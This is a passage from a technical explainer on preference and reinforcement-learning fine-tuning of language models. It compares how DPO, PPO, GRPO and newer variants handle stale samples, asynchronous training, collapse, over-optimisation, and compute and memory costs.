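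DPO is less sensitive to the same drift because it uses the logarithm of the ratio, multiplied by β. If the policy has made each of a chosen answer's 1,000 tokens 1 per cent more likely than the reference did, the log-ratio is about 10 nats, and the margin rises by 1 when β is 0.1. The error weight then falls from 0.5 to 0.27. The update stays small, but it does not correct for where the data came from, because DPO compares the policy with the reference and not with the model that wrote the answers.

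### What clipping does with an old sample

In the objective derived earlier, PPO avoids the enormous product by giving each token its own ratio $\rho$ and clipping it. While $\rho$ is inside the permitted range, the coefficient on the token's score vector is $\rho$ times the advantage. The table gives this coefficient for advantages of +1 and −1, with a permitted range of 0.8 to 1.2.

| Token's ratio, new probability to old | Advantage +1 | Advantage −1 |
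|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | −1.1 |
| 1.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| 5 | 0 | −5 |

PPO clips each token's update on one side only, so it sets no limit on the update for a token that has a negative advantage and has become more likely since it was sampled. If other updates have made such a token five times as likely, PPO pushes it down five times as hard, and a few of these tokens can dominate a batch.

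PPO uses smaller weights, but this makes its gradient biased. The exact weight would be the product of the ratios of all the tokens in the answer, while PPO uses only each token's own ratio. In the example with 1,000 tokens, each token gets a weight of 1.01 instead of 21,000. The update is therefore aimed at improving the answers that the older policy tends to write, which is nearly correct while the two policies are close but gets steadily less accurate as they separate.

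Clipping also biases training against rare tokens. Lambert points out that a token outside the range gets no gradient, which can stop a model from learning a key reasoning step to which it initially assigns a low probability. A token with a probability of 50 per cent can rise to 60 per cent before clipping removes its gradient, but one at 0.1 per cent can rise only to 0.12 per cent. Even if every batch raised the rarer token to its limit, it would need about 34 batches to reach 50 per cent.

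### One ratio for the whole answer

Newer methods clip different quantities. Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) keeps GRPO's advantages but gives each answer a single ratio, the geometric mean of its token ratios. Lambert explains the change by noting that the reward belongs to the whole answer, so the correction should apply to the whole answer, and that token ratios are often numerically unstable, especially in long answers and in large mixture-of-experts models, which run only part of the network for each token.

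In a 100-token answer where one token has a ratio of 5 and the rest have a ratio of 1, PPO either drops that token or multiplies its gradient by five, depending on the sign of the advantage. GSPO weights every token by the geometric mean of the ratios, which is 1.016. This is much steadier, but it is not the exact importance ratio, which is the geometric mean raised to the power of the answer's length. If every token has a ratio of 1.01, GSPO's ratio is 1.01 however long the answer is, while the exact ratio grows with length. GSPO therefore also accepts some bias in exchange for stability, and when it clips, it drops the whole answer.

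Clipped Importance Sampling Policy Optimization (CISPO) caps each token's importance weight but keeps its gradient. A good token with a ratio of 5 gets a weight of, say, 1.2, whereas PPO would give it no gradient. Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE (TOPR) leaves the updates for good answers uncorrected and multiplies the update for a bad answer by its ratio, capped at 1. If the policy has made an old rejected answer a thousand times less likely since it was sampled, the update shrinks by roughly the same factor.

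### Which losses tolerate stale answers

In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured how much sample staleness each loss could tolerate. They trained a 410-million-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts, using a 6.7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judgment to relabel the preference data and score the results. Before each round of training, the policy generated enough summaries for $N$ batches, then made $N$ updates on them. Every update is on-policy when $N = 1$, but when $N = 64$ the last update in a round uses summaries that are 63 updates old, and a run of 256 updates includes only four rounds of generation.

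PPO did best of all the methods at $N = 1$ and about as well at $N = 2$, then got steadily worse as $N$ grew. RLOO also deteriorated. Online DPO deteriorated far less and was the only method to learn a reasonable amount at $N = 64$.

PPO's runs at every $N$ lay on the same curve of win rate against distance from the starting model. Stale answers seem to have slowed PPO down without changing the win rate it reached at a given distance, so longer training might recover some of the lost win rate.

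The reason for DPO's tolerance is less clear. Online DPO uses two answers per prompt, so Noukhovitch and colleagues also tried fine-tuning on the better of two answers. That method was not as tolerant, and they suggest that the contrast between a good and a bad answer helps DPO. The DeepMind team, however, had found that the same baseline did as well on shuffled online data as on fresh data. The two results are probably compatible, because a shuffled dataset contains late, good answers that a weak policy can imitate from the start, while a stale batch contains only answers from an older and usually weaker policy.

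The RLOO result also bears on the claim by Flet-Berliac and colleagues that the paired policy gradient needs no correction for off-policy data. Noukhovitch and colleagues dispute this on theoretical and empirical grounds, and tested a modified RLOO designed to be more robust. The original proof concerns the final optimum when the data cover every answer, and those conditions are far from a run of 256 updates on a few rounds of summaries.

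Larger policies tolerated old answers better. With 2.8 billion parameters, even the run at $N = 64$ ended close to the best trade-off between win rate and drift. A larger reward model reduced over-optimisation but didn't make the policy more tolerant of old answers. The summaries were all at most 128 tokens long, which favours methods that depend on probability ratios.

### Asynchronous training

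Training that can tolerate slightly old answers is useful because it can run at the same time as generation. In ordinary online training, the GPUs that generate text and the GPUs that train take turns, so one group is always idle. In asynchronous training, the generator writes the next batch while the trainer learns from the previous one, so every answer is at least one update old.

Noukhovitch and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B as a general chatbot both ways, on eight H100 GPUs, and had GPT-4o compare its answers with human ones. The starting model won 31.8 per cent of these comparisons.

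| Method | Win rate | Minutes | Average length, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO, synchronous | 57.2% | 213 | 286 |
| Online DPO, asynchronous | 57.2% | 154 | 291 |
| PPO, synchronous | 53.0% | 507 | 220 |
| PPO, asynchronous | 52.6% | 446 | 229 |

Neither method performed measurably worse when trained on answers one update old. Asynchronous training took 28 per cent less time for online DPO and 12 per cent less for PPO. The paper also reports times of 230 and 142 minutes for the same two DPO runs, a saving of 38 per cent. Its headline claim of "38% faster" fits the table above if it refers to speed rather than time saved. On school maths problems with a 1-billion-parameter model, asynchronous online DPO took 129 minutes and solved 52.6 per cent of the problems, while the synchronous version took 218 minutes and solved 52.2 per cent.

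Either generation or training usually still has to wait for the other, and Noukhovitch and colleagues tried to use the idle time. When generation was slower, they made two or three updates on each batch, which gave the smaller models a higher win rate from the same number of samples. When training was slower, they sampled four answers per prompt and trained on the best and the worst. This reached the same win rate in half the updates and about 2.5 times as fast as synchronous training. In both cases, the policy moved further from its starting point for the same win rate.

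Later papers report similar results with slightly stale samples. *LlamaRL* (2025) runs generation and training in parallel, training on answers from the policy's previous iteration, and calls the effect on quality negligible once the program corrects for the answers' age. *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) found that training with on-policy losses was stable when the generators received new weights every one to four updates.

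Sample age is a particular problem for GRPO because it scores each answer against its group. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an update must wait for the whole group, so finished answers get older while the slowest one is still running.

Generation and training can also overlap without any staleness. A batch's gradient is a sum, so a program can compute each answer's contribution as soon as the answer is ready, as long as it updates the weights only after the whole batch is done. *Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) describes a pipeline that runs the two stages concurrently and proves that it stays strictly on-policy regardless of execution order. It reports substantially higher throughput with comparable results.

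### When a stale run collapses

Staleness is measured in updates, but the damage it does depends on how far the policy moves during those updates, which also depends on the learning rate. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, varied both staleness and the learning rate. They trained Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on maths problems, using GRPO with no extra correction, and refreshed the generator every 8, 16 or 32 updates. The table shows the update at which the reward collapsed, which was the same for both models.

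| Updates between refreshes | Learning rate 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | Stable | Stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | Stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Whether a run collapsed depended on the refresh interval multiplied by the learning rate. No run collapsed when this product was 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ or less, and every run collapsed when it was 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more. Doubling the interval therefore requires halving the learning rate, which can cancel out the time saved by asynchrony.

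Among the runs that failed, when they collapsed depended only on the learning rate. Halving the rate doubled the number of updates before collapse. A lower rate can therefore only postpone failure in some cases, so Song and colleagues ran the 3-billion-parameter model for much longer at slightly lower rates, with refreshes every 32 updates. Under the same pattern, the run at 8 × 10⁻⁸ would have collapsed at update 400. It was still healthy after about 1,400 updates, so it had entered a stable regime.

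The agreement in the table is less exact than it looks. Song and colleagues could date a collapse only to a refresh of the generator, so with an interval of 32, collapses at updates 5 and 30 both count as 32. Most settings had only one run, although three seeds gave identical results for the larger model at the longest interval. The main grid also has no fully on-policy runs, so it doesn't show whether fresh answers would have prevented collapse at the highest learning rate.

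The limits do not carry over to other set-ups. Qwen3-8B stayed stable twice as long as the Llama models at the same learning rates. In the Reddit experiments, PPO at $N = 2$ started with a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, well above the Llama models' limit, and did about as well as on-policy training. Differences in task, answer length and algorithm could all contribute to this result.

Better corrections also allow samples to be reused for longer. Huang and colleagues lower the learning rate automatically whenever the effective sample size falls, and subtract a baseline chosen to minimise the noise from old answers. They report stable training on answers up to 128 updates old. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) presents an off-policy method that matched or beat GRPO on competition maths and code generation, and reusing samples made it significantly more sample-efficient. The instability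 of plain GRPO on old data therefore comes at least partly from the algorithm, and reinforcement learning does not always need fresh samples.

### Repeated passes over a fixed dataset

An offline run collects no new data, so its samples become staler with every update. If the starting policy generated the answers, they are 1,000 updates old after 1,000 updates. The DPO loss stays well behaved throughout, but the quality of the policy may deteriorate.

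Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries, using DPO, IPO and the hinge loss SLiC at seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with the dataset's own. For all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference model.

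With a low β, which lets the policy move far from the reference model, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs peaked within the first quarter of a single epoch, then got worse while their divergence kept growing. The exact peak is uncertain because each run had only a few checkpoints. No pair appears twice within the first epoch, so over-optimisation does not require repetition, and the number of epochs is a poor measure of the risk.

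The shape of the decline resembles the one in RLHF. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, trained policies against a learned reward model and tracked their true quality with a second, "gold" reward model. For reinforcement learning the relation has the form

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. Quality peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and declines after that. Rafailov and colleagues found that the same formula fits the win rates of the offline methods, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in $d$ fits about equally well, so the match shows a similar hump and not necessarily a shared mechanism.

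Larger models were less prone to over-optimisation. The 1-billion-parameter model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no over-optimisation with IPO. Smaller models also relied more on crude features, since answer length explained more of the variation in their implicit rewards. Penalising length changed the trade-off between divergence and win rate but did not prevent the decline.

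These experiments stop at one epoch, but Kim and colleagues tested repeated passes. Offline DPO got worse after its first pass on Reddit summaries, whereas a chat model was still much better after three passes than at the start. Developers therefore have to test extra epochs on their own task.

### What the methods cost

In the synchronous online chatbot run timed by Noukhovitch and colleagues, each step took 21 seconds to generate and 33 seconds to train, so generation was 39 per cent of the elapsed time. On maths problems, generation took 12.2 seconds and training 12.8, which raised generation's share to 49 per cent. The share was higher because a simple check of the final answer, which takes a tenth of a second, replaced the reward model.

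Elapsed time, however, overstates how much computation generation used. The chatbot run used one GPU to generate and seven to train, so generation accounted for only about 8 per cent of active GPU time. Waiting took up more GPU time than generation did. On these figures, the eight GPUs were idle for about 42 per cent of the time they were reserved.

This weakens one of the main arguments for offline training. At 33 seconds a step, a run with the same number of updates and no generation would take about 128 minutes. The synchronous online run took 213 minutes and the asynchronous one 154. Offline training would therefore take 40 per cent less time than the synchronous run but only 17 per cent less than the asynchronous one, not counting the work of producing its dataset. The asynchronous run took longer than 128 minutes because copying weights between GPUs took time and the two processes,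 both written in Python, partly blocked each other.

The calculation depends heavily on the task and the software. These answers were short, at most 1,024 tokens, whereas OffSeeker reports that each online step with live web searches took 20 to 30 minutes. A standard training library took about 60 seconds on four GPUs to write a batch of maths answers. vLLM, a library built for generation, wrote the same batch in 11.5 seconds on one GPU.

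The memory needed for weights depends on the number of networks. In 16-bit numbers, the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take 16 gigabytes. If all the networks are the same size, DPO needs 32 gigabytes for weights, or 16 with stored reference log-probabilities. GRPO with a reward model needs 48, and PPO needs 64. Asynchronous systems need another copy for the generator. PPO's value network also needs memory beyond its weights, because training it requires storing its gradients and optimiser state. In the chatbot experiment, this extra memory use forced smaller batches, which together with the extra training made PPO more than twice as slow as online DPO.

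PPO was also harder to tune. Noukhovitch and colleagues had to lower its KL coefficient for the chatbot, saw an odd spike in its divergence, and suspect that better settings would have narrowed the gap in win rate. On maths, they report that online DPO needed essentially no tuning, unlike PPO and RLOO. PPO's need for tuning is consistent with the large gains that Xu and colleagues got from repairing its set-up. Offline DPO is easy to start but sensitive to β and the stopping point, which can determine whether a run ends near its peak or well past it.

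### A smooth loss and a good model

The DPO loss can keep falling while the model gets worse, because it measures only the margin between stored answers. Offline training therefore owes part of its reputation for stability to an orderly loss curve that can hide this decline. Suppose training has raised a chosen answer's log-probability by 15 nats and lowered the rejected answer's by 15. With β = 0.1, the margin is 3 and the loss is 0.049. Both would be the same if training had lowered the chosen answer's log-probability by 100 nats and the rejected answer's by 130, but the policy would then practically never write the answer that people preferred.

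Rafailov and colleagues compared the loss with the win rate across their checkpoints and found no strong relationship. The share of pairs that the policy ranked correctly did not predict win rate any better. For IPO, this accuracy had a weak positive link with win rate, but the link disappeared when they compared models of the same size. In pretraining, by contrast, a lower loss usually means a better model.

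The loss in reinforcement learning is even less informative. GRPO's advantages add up to zero within each group. If each answer counts equally, the policy part of the loss is therefore zero at the first update on a fresh batch, when every ratio is 1, however good or bad the answers are. Developers watch the reward instead, but it can also mislead. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the learned reward kept improving after the gold reward had begun to fall. Song and colleagues found that unstable GRPO runs could improve on both training and validation problems before they collapsed. They also tested the angle between successive gradients as an early warning, but near the edge of stability it changed only shortly before the failure.

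When a program checks the policy's answers during online training, a collapse lowers the training reward because the failed answers score badly. A DPO run lacks this signal because the policy generates no answers during training. To notice a decline, the developer has to generate answers from intermediate checkpoints and have a person or a reliable judge compare them.
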